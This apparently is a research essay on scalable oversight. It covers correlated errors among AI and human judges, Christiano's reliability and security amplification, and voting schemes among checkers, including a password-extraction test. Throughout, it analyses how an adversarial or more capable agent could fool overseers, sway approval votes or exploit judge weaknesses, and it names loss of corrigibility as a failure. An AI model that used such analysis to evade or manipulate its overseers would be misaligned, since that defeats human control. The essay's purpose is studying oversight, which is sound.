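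Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. AdaBoost sets these weights from errors measured against correct labels. RAVEN has no correct labels, so it sets the weights by how well each teacher's labels fit the student's own predictions. In most cases, the teacher with the highest final weight was also the most accurate. RAVEN improved on the best competing method by 33% to 57%, depending on the task.

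An untrained student may favour whichever teacher resembles it most. To prevent this, RAVEN first trains the student only on inputs where all the teachers agree. This works if unanimous labels are usually correct. The teachers in the main experiments differ only in their random starting points, so they may well share some mistakes, and the student will then begin its training on some wrong labels.

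## On which inputs do human and AI judges do worse than chance?

Voting removes a judge's errors if they are spread thinly over all inputs, but not if they are concentrated on inputs where the success rate p(x) is below 1/2. Per-input measurements from 2025 and 2026 point mostly to concentrated errors. Many of them come from models answering exam questions, which is not quite the same task as judging someone else's answer.

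The threshold of 1/2 applies to verdicts with two possible answers. Many of the tests below have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and a vote fails whenever a wrong option is more popular than the right one. A model that picks the right option 40% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time is well above chance, but a vote among enough of its runs will get the question wrong.

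### One model, many attempts

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed public records in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered GPQA questions in runs of 50 attempts. They calculated that if every question had the model's average success rate, the most common answer would be wrong in at most 0.6% of runs in three versions of the experiment and 8.8% in the fourth. The actual share was between 42% and 60%, so the errors cannot be spread evenly across questions.

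They also tested whether a model's attempts at one question are independent. They used its other runs on the question to estimate which wrong answers it preferred, then simulated independent answers with those preferences. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong runs. On AIME, a maths competition without answer options, it reproduced 59% to 78%. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. A fixed success rate p(x) with independent noise therefore describes the open models well and GPT-4.1 less well, though the two groups' answers were collected differently, which may explain some of the gap.

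On some questions, a model's success rate is far below the 25% expected from guessing. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, 16 attempts at each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. It never found the right option on 32 of them. Sixteen random guesses would all be wrong about 1% of the time, or on about two questions.

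*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers per question from two smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B was right 34.2% of the time and Llama-3-8B 27.3%, barely above chance. In a second set of samples, Qwen's readable answers were all wrong on ten questions and all right on only two. Voting raised the averages slightly, to 36.9% and 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Many of these losses were small, because a model that is right one time in ten can lose only ten points. On Qwen's worst question, though, voting cut accuracy by 47 points, from almost half to almost zero. Gains of up to 66 points on a few questions kept the average up.

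Strong agreement among runs was a poor guide to correctness. Where at least three quarters of the runs agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Qwen was no less confident in runs that disagreed with the majority. In a typical one, it rated its chosen option hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next option.

These rates come from small models on a test whose writers deliberately made the wrong options plausible. Choosing questions that people or models tend to get wrong produces low scores, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reported higher averages but found the same pattern. Three models answered 150 questions 16 times each, and the majority was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases.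 In the other 57%, no way of choosing among the attempts could have given the right answer. A model with a success rate of 17% or more on a question would miss 16 times in a row about 5% of the time or less, so the success rate on most of those questions is probably below 17%.

Stronger models make fewer errors but still repeat them. Bahuguna reports a study by a different Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning. For 60% of the errors, the model's answers to the different wordings had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the wrong answer was identical every time. Errors with a score that high make up roughly 6% of all questions, about the share of hard inputs in the 94/6 example.

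### How success rates pile up near zero

If a reliable check can pick out a correct attempt, it matters how small the success rates get. The chance that k independent attempts at one problem all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Across a whole set of problems, earlier work had found that the average success rate follows a power law,

−log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b),

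with constants a and b that depend on the model and the test. Once most problems are solved, the left side is roughly the share still unsolved, so this share falls much more slowly than any single problem's chance of failure.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using data from the old and weak Pythia models on 128 competition maths problems. The answers are not multiple-choice, so the chance level is close to zero. On each problem, the failure rate did shrink exponentially, so the slow average decline has to come from the mix of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The share of problems with a success rate below some small t is then proportional to t^b.

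If b is 1/2, problems with a success rate below 0.01% are a tenth as common as problems with a rate below 1%. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts the unsolved share only tenfold. For a single problem with a success rate of 1%, the same increase cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 37% to practically nothing.

The maths models do poorly on these problems, but not worse than guessing, since a guess would almost never be right. If answers can be checked reliably, even a 0.1% success rate is useful. But no finite number of attempts can distinguish a success rate of zero from one too small to observe.

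### Errors that different models share

A vote among different models could still succeed if the models failed on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and architectures.

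This matters for oversight because an AI judge may mark an answer by comparing it with its own. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges using the most accurate model from each company. When a judge gets a question wrong, it rejects every correct answer. If another model is also wrong, the judge accepts that model's answer whenever the two match. They match 60% of the time on average, so the judge's verdict on these wrong answers is right only 40% of the time, worse than chance. The judges therefore overrated weaker models, and they also underrated stronger ones.

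In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models. All 15 were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on five. On 22 others, three or fewer were right, so a model picked at random from the 15 would do worse than a blind guess. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions. If the models had had the same average accuracy of about 75% but made independent errors, the vote would have been wrong on about 2%.

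Some of the hardest questions are unfair. Of the ten hardest, two depend on a government resolution the models were not shown, one depends on a court ruling issued after they were trained, and one has the contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)". Other questions show a weakness in the models. In two of the five questions that every model missed, the right answers were "both" and "none", and the models chose a more concrete option.

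Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people was counted as correct. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of these, or 9%. About half of the errors on the 51 pairs came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the errors are minority opinions.

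| Study and task | Inputs | Blind guess | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 305 | 25% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 1,000 | 33% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 1,000 | 33% | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 1,000 | 50% | 91.2% | 88.7% |

In all four rows, all or nearly all of the models are well above chance on average, but their vote is no better than the best model alone. A panel can be more accurate than its best member, though, as the one in *SynthAVE* (2026) is. That panel checks product labels for online shops and has 21 judges, made from combinations of models and prompts. Their errors are so correlated that they are worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from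 different families, so adding a new model helps more than adding a new prompt.

Comparing the judges also doesn't reveal which errors they share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for supervisors that give numerical labels. Suppose two of them rate an answer 7 and 9. If the true rating is 8, their errors are −1 and +1. If it is 5, their errors are +2 and +4. The ratings are the same in both cases, so detecting the large shared error in the second case requires knowing the true rating.

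### People who have seen the model's answer

For human judges, the most informative study is *Confirmation bias* (2025) by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues. It concerns scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to check AI systems more capable than themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, so chance was 50%. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four, and they told participants that it was right most but not all of the time.

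People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time by itself. When the model's original answer was wrong, people ended up right in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), clearly below chance. They were therefore right about 82% of the time on the other questions. The conversations pushed people towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone who started undecided to 69% confidence in the wrong option when the model was wrong, and to 82% confidence in the right option when it was right. People could therefore tell the two cases apart a little, but not enough to avoid being misled.

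The 37.5% is an average over many questions, and the judges' accuracy on some of them may well have been above one half. Even so, reweighting would reduce the judges' edge to zero once the questions the model got wrong had about 72% of the weight, up from 25%. A cap that lets no question exceed 2.8 times its starting weight would preserve a small edge, but a much looser cap would not.

A second experiment was meant to give people better conditions. Its 106 participants were paid freelancers who worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The research left them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group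 who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. An overall accuracy of 74% means that participants did worse than chance on the model's wrong answers if they accepted more than 82% of its right ones.

A more capable model can make judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI consultant argued for the wrong one of two answers half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so they were less accurate.

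### Judges that recover an edge

Ten people answered the second experiment's questions using web search, without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, as often as those who had GPT-4's help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, and two scored 50% and 58%. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that search alone can give people an edge over chance on hard questions. Someone who has not seen the model's answer also has less reason to repeat its mistakes, which matters more for a vote than a slightly higher average.

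Reading the model's arguments for each option can also help. Half of the participants in the first experiment did this before questioning the model, and they were more accurate than the others when its original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people overcame a wrong answer, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right option this time. People could not correct a model in either of these ways if its wrong answers were consistent.

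Recchia and colleagues found little benefit from breaking a task into parts. An AI system that split answers into single factual claims, checked each one by web search and combined the results was no more accurate than a model asked directly. The research questions that GPT-4 wrote for participants did not help either, and experts considered only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

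A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a judge. Jin and colleagues had a model with 3.8 billion parameters comment on each of Phi-4's answers, which Phi-4 then revised. The number of GPQA questions that Phi-4 never got right in 16 attempts fell from 32 to 19. First-attempt accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, so the benefit depends on recognizing a right answer among many wrong ones. The benefit disappeared when they deliberately reused comments that had turned right answers into wrong ones, which left 33 questions unsolved. Even with ordinary criticism, the 19 unsolved questions are far more than the two that blind guessing would leave.

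## What does reliability amplification assume in its place?

Reliability amplification assumes an agent that has only a small probability of failing on any input, and tries to make that probability smaller. Boosting instead starts with a learner that is barely better than chance, but requires it to stay better than chance on every distribution. Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification in October 2016 to fix a weakness in capability amplification, another of his ideas.

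Capability amplification combines many copies of a fast, weak agent into a slower, stronger system. For example, one copy might split a question into parts, have other copies answer them, and combine the answers. If a single bad answer can spoil the result, the system is less reliable than each copy. Ten copies that each fail independently 1% of the time give a system that fails 9.6% of the time.

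Christiano wanted to repeat the process by training a new fast agent to imitate the system and then combining copies of that agent. Suppose each round uses ten copies and training removes none of the failures. If the first agent fails once in a million times, the failure rate reaches about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six.

### What "ε-close to benign" implies

A policy is a rule for what an agent does on each input, and Christiano calls a policy benign if it behaves acceptably on all inputs. He starts with a distribution A over policies. A is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some distribution over benign policies is at most ε. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Christiano also describes this more simply, saying that a policy drawn from A is good with probability 1 −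 ε and adversarial with probability ε.

This premise limits the probability of failure on each input. A policy drawn from a distribution over benign policies behaves badly on a given input x with probability 0, so a policy drawn from A does so with probability at most ε. This limit holds for every x, so it also holds for every weighted average over inputs.

If the task is a yes-or-no verdict and only the correct verdict is acceptable, the agent's success rate p(x) is at least 1 − ε on every input. With ε = 1%, its edge over random guessing is at least 0.49 on every distribution, while boosting would work with an edge of 0.01. Because the same fixed agent meets the weak learning assumption on every distribution, it doesn't need boosting. A majority vote of three independent runs has an error of at most 0.03% on every input, and a majority vote of five has at most 0.001%.

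The judge that was right on 95% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones has an average error of 9.5%, but its ε is at least 0.8, because there is at least one hard input on which it fails at least 80% of the time. A judge that always fails on one input in a million has an ε of 1.

The premise is even stronger than a limit on the probability of failure for each input, because with probability 1 − ε a single draw is good on all inputs at once. With ε = 1%, one agent drawn from A has at least a 99% chance of handling a hundred questions acceptably, compared with only 37% for an agent that fails independently on 1% of questions.

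### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's procedure for a single decision has three steps.

1. Draw three agents independently from A.
2. Let them talk for a while, and then have each propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes, and choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are benign, the action is acceptable. If two or three are bad, Christiano gives the decision up as lost. This happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, the same expression as in Schapire's vote of three rules, and for small ε it is rare enough to ignore. The interesting case is one bad agent among two benign ones, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)². Let q be the probability that the group then adopts the bad agent's proposal. The total probability of failure is at most

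3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about 3εq + 3ε² when ε is small. If the group picks at random, q is 1/3 and the vote gains nothing, as Shah points out in *Alignment Newsletter*, his weekly digest of AI safety research. The group is three times as likely as a single agent to contain a bad member, and it follows that member a third of the time.

A group can serve as a single agent in a larger group of three. The table shows how this changes the failure rate, starting from 1% and assuming that q stays the same at every level.

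| q | Failure rate after one vote | Levels of voting to get below 0.1% | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.62% | 5 | 243 |
| 0.3 | 0.91% | 24 | 282 billion |
| 1/3 | 1.01% | never | |
| 0.5 | 1.50% | never | |

So reliability amplification also needs a better-than-chance condition, with a threshold of one third instead of one half. As in boosting, a small advantage is enough in principle but can require an impractical amount of computation.

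### Recognizing a bad proposal

The premise that A is ε-close to benign limits how often A acts badly, but it doesn't give a value for q, because an agent that means well can still fail to notice that someone else's proposal is bad. Christiano hopes that benign agents can recognize one another, or recognize good actions, at a rate better than chance.

Under approval voting, this hope depends on two separate abilities, recognizing a good proposal and rejecting a bad one. Suppose each benign agent approves its own proposal, approves the other benign proposal with probability s, and approves the bad one with probability t, all independently. The bad agent approves only its own proposal, since any other approval would help its rivals. If the benign agents are never fooled (t = 0), the bad proposal can win only when neither benign agent approves the other's proposal. All three proposals then have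 one approval each, and a random tie-break picks the winner, so the bad proposal wins with probability q = (1 − s)²/3. If the benign agents approve each other's proposals half the time, q is about 0.08.

Suppose the benign agents always approve each other's proposals, but each has a probability t of being fooled into approving the bad one. The bad proposal wins if it fools both agents and ties with the other two proposals if it fools one, so its chance of being chosen is q = t² + 2t(1 − t)/3. If t is 10%, q is 0.07. If t is 50%, q is 0.42, which is worse than picking at random. The vote helps only if each benign agent rejects the bad proposal at least 59% of the time.

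In boosting, the algorithm picks the hard cases, but in the vote of three an adversary picks the proposal, and it will choose the one most likely to pass. The relevant t is therefore the approval rate, on a given input, of the most persuasive bad proposal the adversary can find. An average over typical bad proposals would underestimate this rate. If the rate is above 41% on some input, the vote makes failure more likely on that input, whatever t is on others.

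### Many acceptable answers

Engineers have long protected against faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because all the correct runs agree. But when an agent writes an email or chooses a research plan, there may be many acceptable answers, and two benign agents may never give the same one.

In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the agents that pick good answers can't agree with one another, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can get the failure rate below 1%.

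Choosing the most common answer can be harmful. Suppose 2% of agents are bad and all give the same bad answer, while the other 98% are split evenly among 99 good answers. Each good answer then gets about 0.99% of the draws and the bad one gets 2%. With enough draws, the most common answer is almost certainly the bad one.

The agents therefore talk before they propose answers, and they approve proposals instead of checking whether they match. The procedure assumes that benign agents can settle on one acceptable answer, or at least recognize each other's answers as acceptable. Christiano says reliability amplification is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

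### Independent draws

A reader of the proposal asked whether it relies on the agents being independent, since combining three identical agents wouldn't help. Christiano agreed that it does. The agents have to be separate draws from A, so that one can be bad while the others are good.

Copies of one trained model may not meet this requirement. If chance during training decides whether an agent is bad, three copies of the agent are either all good or all bad, and voting leaves the failure rate at ε. Flaws that cause only some of the failures still set a floor if all copies share them. For example, if a tenth of a 1% failure rate comes from a shared flaw, no number of votes gets the rate below 0.1%. The correlated errors of AI judges suggest that such floors are common, at least for mistakes of knowledge.

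### Balanced abilities

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. In Christiano's extreme case, each sampled agent is a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. Two humans who deliberate with a superintelligence probably can't prevent a bad outcome, because it will have far more influence on the result than either of them.

A bad agent that is more capable than the others can do damage even if they never adopt its proposal, because it can influence which of their proposals they choose. Suppose one benign proposal in ten has a hidden flaw that only the bad agent can see. Two benign agents choosing at random between their proposals pick a flawed one 10% of the time. If the bad agent has the deciding vote, the group picks a flawed one whenever either proposal is flawed, which is 19% of the time. With ε = 1%, about 3% of groups contain one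 bad agent, so this adds 0.26 percentage points to the risk of a flawed action, nearly as much as the 0.32% failure rate in the table for q = 0.1. If the bad agent is no smarter than the benign agents, they can offset its influence by choosing the better proposal more often.

An experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that this assumption matters. Stronger AI consultants made human judges less accurate, and the judges had no second benign agent in the conversation who might have helped.

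### A sequence of decisions

Voting separately on each action is not enough when the actions depend on a plan. Suppose the best way to do a job is to think for a long time and then follow the resulting plan. Three benign agents will form three different plans and propose three different first steps. Choosing one step commits the group to the agent that proposed it, because the other two don't know the plan and can't continue it. If that agent fails later, voting no longer protects against the failure.

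The agents therefore have to be able to build a shared version of whatever an agent would otherwise keep in its own head. It would also be enough if any two could build it and the third could arbitrate when one of them fails. This would help a lot over a long job. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of failing at each step, relying on it alone for 100 steps leads to a failure 63% of the time. Voting at each step reduces this to 28% with q = 0.1, and to 3% if the group never adopts a bad proposal. Without a shared plan, the group may have to depend on a single agent from the first step.

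### What reliability costs

Each agent in the group has a fixed time limit and must spend some of that time arguing about proposals, which leaves less time to work on the problem. Reliability amplification therefore lowers capability, just as capability amplification lowers reliability. The scheme works only if alternating the two can improve both capability and reliability.

Suppose one round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, and one round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Offsetting the extra failures from one capability round takes log R′/log R reliability rounds, and these cost Δ·log R′/log R in capability. There is a net gain when that cost is below Δ′, which is Christiano's condition:

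Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose a capability round adds 3 units of capability and multiplies failures by ten. With q = 0.1 and a very small ε, a vote divides the failure rate by about 3.3, so two votes more than undo the tenfold increase. If each vote lowers capability by one unit, a cycle of one capability round and two votes gains one unit and ends with slightly fewer failures than it began with. If each vote lowers capability by 1.6 units, no mixture of the two steps improves both capability and reliability.

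The outlook is better if benign agents always reach the right consensus, so that q is 0 and a vote reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε². Suppose it takes three capability rounds to make up for the capability lost in one vote, and each round multiplies the failure rate by ten. A failure rate of one in ten million rises to one in ten thousand over the three rounds, and the vote then reduces it to three in a hundred million, which is lower than at the start. But the same cycle raises a failure rate of one in a million to three in a million, so it helps only if the initial rate is small enough.

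Christiano expected that real agents would recognize bad proposals imperfectly, so that a vote would reduce the failure probability by a constant factor instead of squaring it. The reliability of the human and of the training method also limits how small ε can get. He considered the condition quite plausible but by no means certain, and thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if it doesn't hold.

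### Does failure depend on the input?

When Christiano republished the proposal in 2019, Shah objected in a comment that it seems to need a small probability of failure on every input. If an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, a vote among its copies makes failure on those questions even more likely. Shah then recalled that Christiano had a separate proposal, security amplification, for that problem.

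Shah's best guess at the remaining failure for reliability amplification to prevent was that an agent might stop being corrigible, meaning roughly that it would no longer help people correct it. Corrigibility could be a property of the agent's motivation as a whole, so losing it need not depend on the question. This would also explain why failures multiply, since one incorrigible agent could corrupt everything built on its answer. But he couldn't see what would cause such a failure. He would expect a particular input to trigger it, and if the agents only saw inputs too small to do so, there would be no reason to assume a failure probability. In the newsletter he said he was "pretty confused" about what the technique protects against, and a week later he said the same about security amplification.

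In his reply to the reader who asked about independence, Christiano wrote that a benign policy has to be benign for all inputs, and that security amplification is the analogous problem for a policy that fails on a small fraction of them. So reliability amplification does assume that the chance of failure is at most ε on every input, as Shah suspected. The definition doesn't answer Shah's other question, whether anything real fails in this way.

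Reliability amplification can remove failures that occur at random, but not mistakes that a model repeats on every attempt. Mistakes of knowledge are mostly of the repeated kind, since models such as Phi-4 miss some questions every time. Random variation in a model's output is a better candidate, because a model that usually handles a request well may occasionally respond badly for reasons unrelated to the request.

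### Failing overseers in training

A separate vote may be unnecessary if training removes random failures by itself. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, has a form of reliability amplification built in. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and fails with probability 1%, its failures change the average score of any action by at most 0.01. A disastrous action that deserves 0 averages at most 0.01, while a good one that deserves 0.9 averages at least 0.89, so a well-trained agent avoids the disaster. This also works only if the overseer rarely fails on any given input. If it reliably gives full marks to one kind of disaster, the agent will learn to cause it. Imperfect training can also leave the agent with some probability of making bad decisions, which later rounds of capability amplification would multiply.

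Richard Möhn (rmoehn) set out to test whether an explicit vote is needed, in a project that Christiano funded. According to *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he wanted to learn when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. He planned to start from the code of *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, in which a model learns from an overseer built partly from copies of that model. He then planned to make the overseer fail deliberately, measure how often the trained model failed, and repeat the test with reinforcement learning.

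Möhn published one set of experiments, in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*. The model learned to be more reliable than its overseer. This is to be expected if the injected failures followed no pattern, because a learner that sees many examples picks up what the examples have in common. He called the result encouraging, but said that the experiments gave few insights and that his mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020, so the project never reached the harder question of overseers whose failures follow a pattern.

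### Checkers that vote on one output at a time

In September 2026, Watts and Sokol published a scheme that keeps the approval vote but doesn't need a generator that rarely fails. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model generates an output and n checkers, each an independent run of a model, vote on whether it is acceptable. If at least k approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator starts again and the checkers vote on the new output. The checkers don't talk to one another or to the generator, so a persuasive agent can't sway the vote through discussion. They also don't have to agree on a single best answer, so it isn't a problem if many answers are acceptable.

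Suppose a share b of the generator's outputs is bad, and let P_b and P_g be the probabilities that a bad output and a good output get at least k approvals. The share of released outputs that are bad is

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

If all good outputs have the same approval rate and all bad ones have a lower one, the chance that an approved output is bad is always below b, the chance before checking. The threshold of one half no longer applies. Checkers that approve 30% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones would be enough, though they would require repeated attempts.

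Real outputs differ in how convincing they are, and the theorem allows for this. Watts and Sokol prove that if the output with the strictly highest approval rate is safe, suitable choices of n and k make the failure rate fall exponentially as the system uses more computation. For example, suppose the best safe output has an approval rate of 70%, the most convincing unsafe one has 50%, and the system requires 60% of the checkers to approve. The safe output nearly always passes. The unsafe one passes about 3% of the time with 100 checkers and about 0.004% of the time with 400.

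The condition concerns the most convincing bad output, so an average over bad outputs can't establish it. Suppose that half the time a generator produces a safe output with a 70% approval rate, and once in 10,000 attempts it produces a bad one with a 90% approval rate. Whatever n and k are, the bad output is at least as likely to pass as the safe one. If all the generator's other outputs are easy to reject, at least 0.02% of released outputs are bad, and stricter thresholds increase this share. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

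The paper tests the scheme on one maths problem and one attempt to extract a password, using small, older OpenAI models. In the maths test, the user insisted on a wrong answer, and the generator gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the 1,000 released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the test probably used three, because the paper's formula gives roughly the predicted error rate of 15.5% with a threshold of three and less than 4% with four.

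In the password test, a customer service bot gave away the secret in 11 of 50 trials. With checkers, 32 of 1,000 released replies gave it away. The checkers rejected another 137 replies, only one of them wrongly. About 15% of all the bot's replies in that run, released or rejected, were unsafe, so the checkers cut the rate roughly fivefold.

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate, and their more careful estimate is that the failure rate could reach one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the maths test and 160 times in the password test. These figures rest on samples of 100 and 50 outputs. A sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing a kind of output that appears once in 100 attempts, and one rare but convincing leak would keep the failure rate far above one in a trillion. Each test also used only one prompt. The condition may well have held for both, but a different customer's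 trick could produce a leak that the checkers approve more often than any safe reply.

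## What do the proposals offer for inputs on which the overseer always fails?

Reliability amplification can't help with an input on which the overseer always fails, because the vote is then among three bad proposals. For this case, Christiano proposed security amplification, also in October 2016. It aims to make such inputs harder to find, not to eliminate them.

He thinks any human judge has many inputs on which they always fail. Trickery, threats or a bug in the software that collects their judgements can make a sensible person behave badly, and experience with computer security suggests that complicated systems have plenty of such weak points. A model that learns to imitate the judge inherits them. A system that searches hard for outputs the judge approves of will tend to find them, since exploiting a weakness can earn more approval than doing good work.

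### Effort instead of share

Christiano prefers to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of random inputs that are bad. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a spam filter passes any email that contains a certain odd word. Random emails almost never contain it, but a spammer who learns the word from a former employee needs only one try. If finding a bad input takes exponential effort, nobody will encounter one in practice.

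In a discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has criticized much of his work, Christiano stated the property he wants to preserve. In the terms used here, it is:

*For every distribution D that a searcher can produce with limited effort, the overseer handles an input drawn from D acceptably with high probability.*

Boosting would need a fixed judge to be right more than half the time on every input. Under Christiano's condition, the judge may fail on an input every time, as long as finding that input is hard enough. But once somebody has found such an input, nothing limits its weight, since they can submit it repeatedly.

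The condition is close to smooth boosting when the searcher is unsophisticated. Suppose the searcher draws N random inputs and submits whichever looks most promising. It submits any given input with probability at most N times that input's natural weight, so it can produce only smooth distributions. If bad inputs make up a share f of the natural distribution, this searcher succeeds with probability at most N·f. Good average performance by the overseer therefore gives some protection against such a searcher. The bound no longer applies if the searcher uses each attempt to decide what to try next.

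AdaBoost also searches for inputs the judge gets wrong, as its run on the four-input example showed. Unlike most attackers, it has the correct labels, but it can only reweight the examples it already has. A judge could therefore have a large edge on every reweighting of the training set and still fail whenever an attacker writes an input outside that set.

"Limited effort" is much vaguer than γ or κ. Christiano would settle for security against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could run. Dai objected that nobody knows how to state this limit precisely enough to prove anything from it. The alternative is to have a red team attack the system so that its owners can fix the weaknesses it finds, but this leaves in place any kinds of weakness the team can't find.

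### Multiplying the difficulty

Security amplification uses many copies of a policy to build a more secure but slower one. If one step turns a policy that takes a second to run into one that takes a day, repeating the step directly on the result would produce a policy that takes about 237 years. Training therefore has to compress the slow policy into a fast one after each step. Christiano calls this distillation.

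He wants each step to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose finding a bad input takes 10⁸ attempts at first, and each step doubles this. After 74 steps it takes more than 10³⁰ attempts, which is more than anyone could make. If each step only added another 10⁸ attempts, the total after 74 steps would be 7.5 billion, which a computer could make.

The starting judge must already be fairly secure. If it often fails on random inputs, Christiano thinks nothing can be done, because the slow policy uses many copies and each one sees some input. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of getting a bad input, the chance that none of them fails is about 0.004%. The table shows how quickly random attempts find a bad input.

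| Share of bad inputs | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 46% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The 6% row corresponds to the judge from the 94/6 example. If a wrong verdict counts as bad behaviour, that judge is far too insecure to be a starting point for security amplification, and so are most of the human and AI judges whose error rates appear in the previous sections. Christiano means something worse than a wrong verdict, roughly a failure to do anything like what people wanted. Humans may be secure enough by that standard, but security amplification then does nothing about ordinary mistakes on hard questions.

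He later suggested how to check. One person writing a test question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that even mild attempts to pick promising questions would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as picking at random, so a team's questions could be equivalent to 100 million random ones. He would be surprised if that turned up an attack on a careful overseer, and felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. These are guesses, and he reported no such test.

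### Meta-execution

The method Christiano proposed is meta-execution, in which no copy of the judge sees the whole input. The copies work with messages, which consist of text and pointers to other messages or to other copies. A pointer is a label such as [red] that stands for something the reader hasn't opened. The process begins with a question like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving [blue]?" A copy can then do four things:

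- open a pointer,
- start a new copy,
- send a message to a copy and read the reply,
- or finish by replying to whoever asked.

For instance, a copy can sort a list by sending the request "sort the list [purple]" and getting back "the sorted version is [black]", without looking at either list. Each operation uses part of a fixed budget, and a copy that delegates a question must pass on some of its budget too. Messages and copies never change. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the original and adds a new copy that remembers the exchange.

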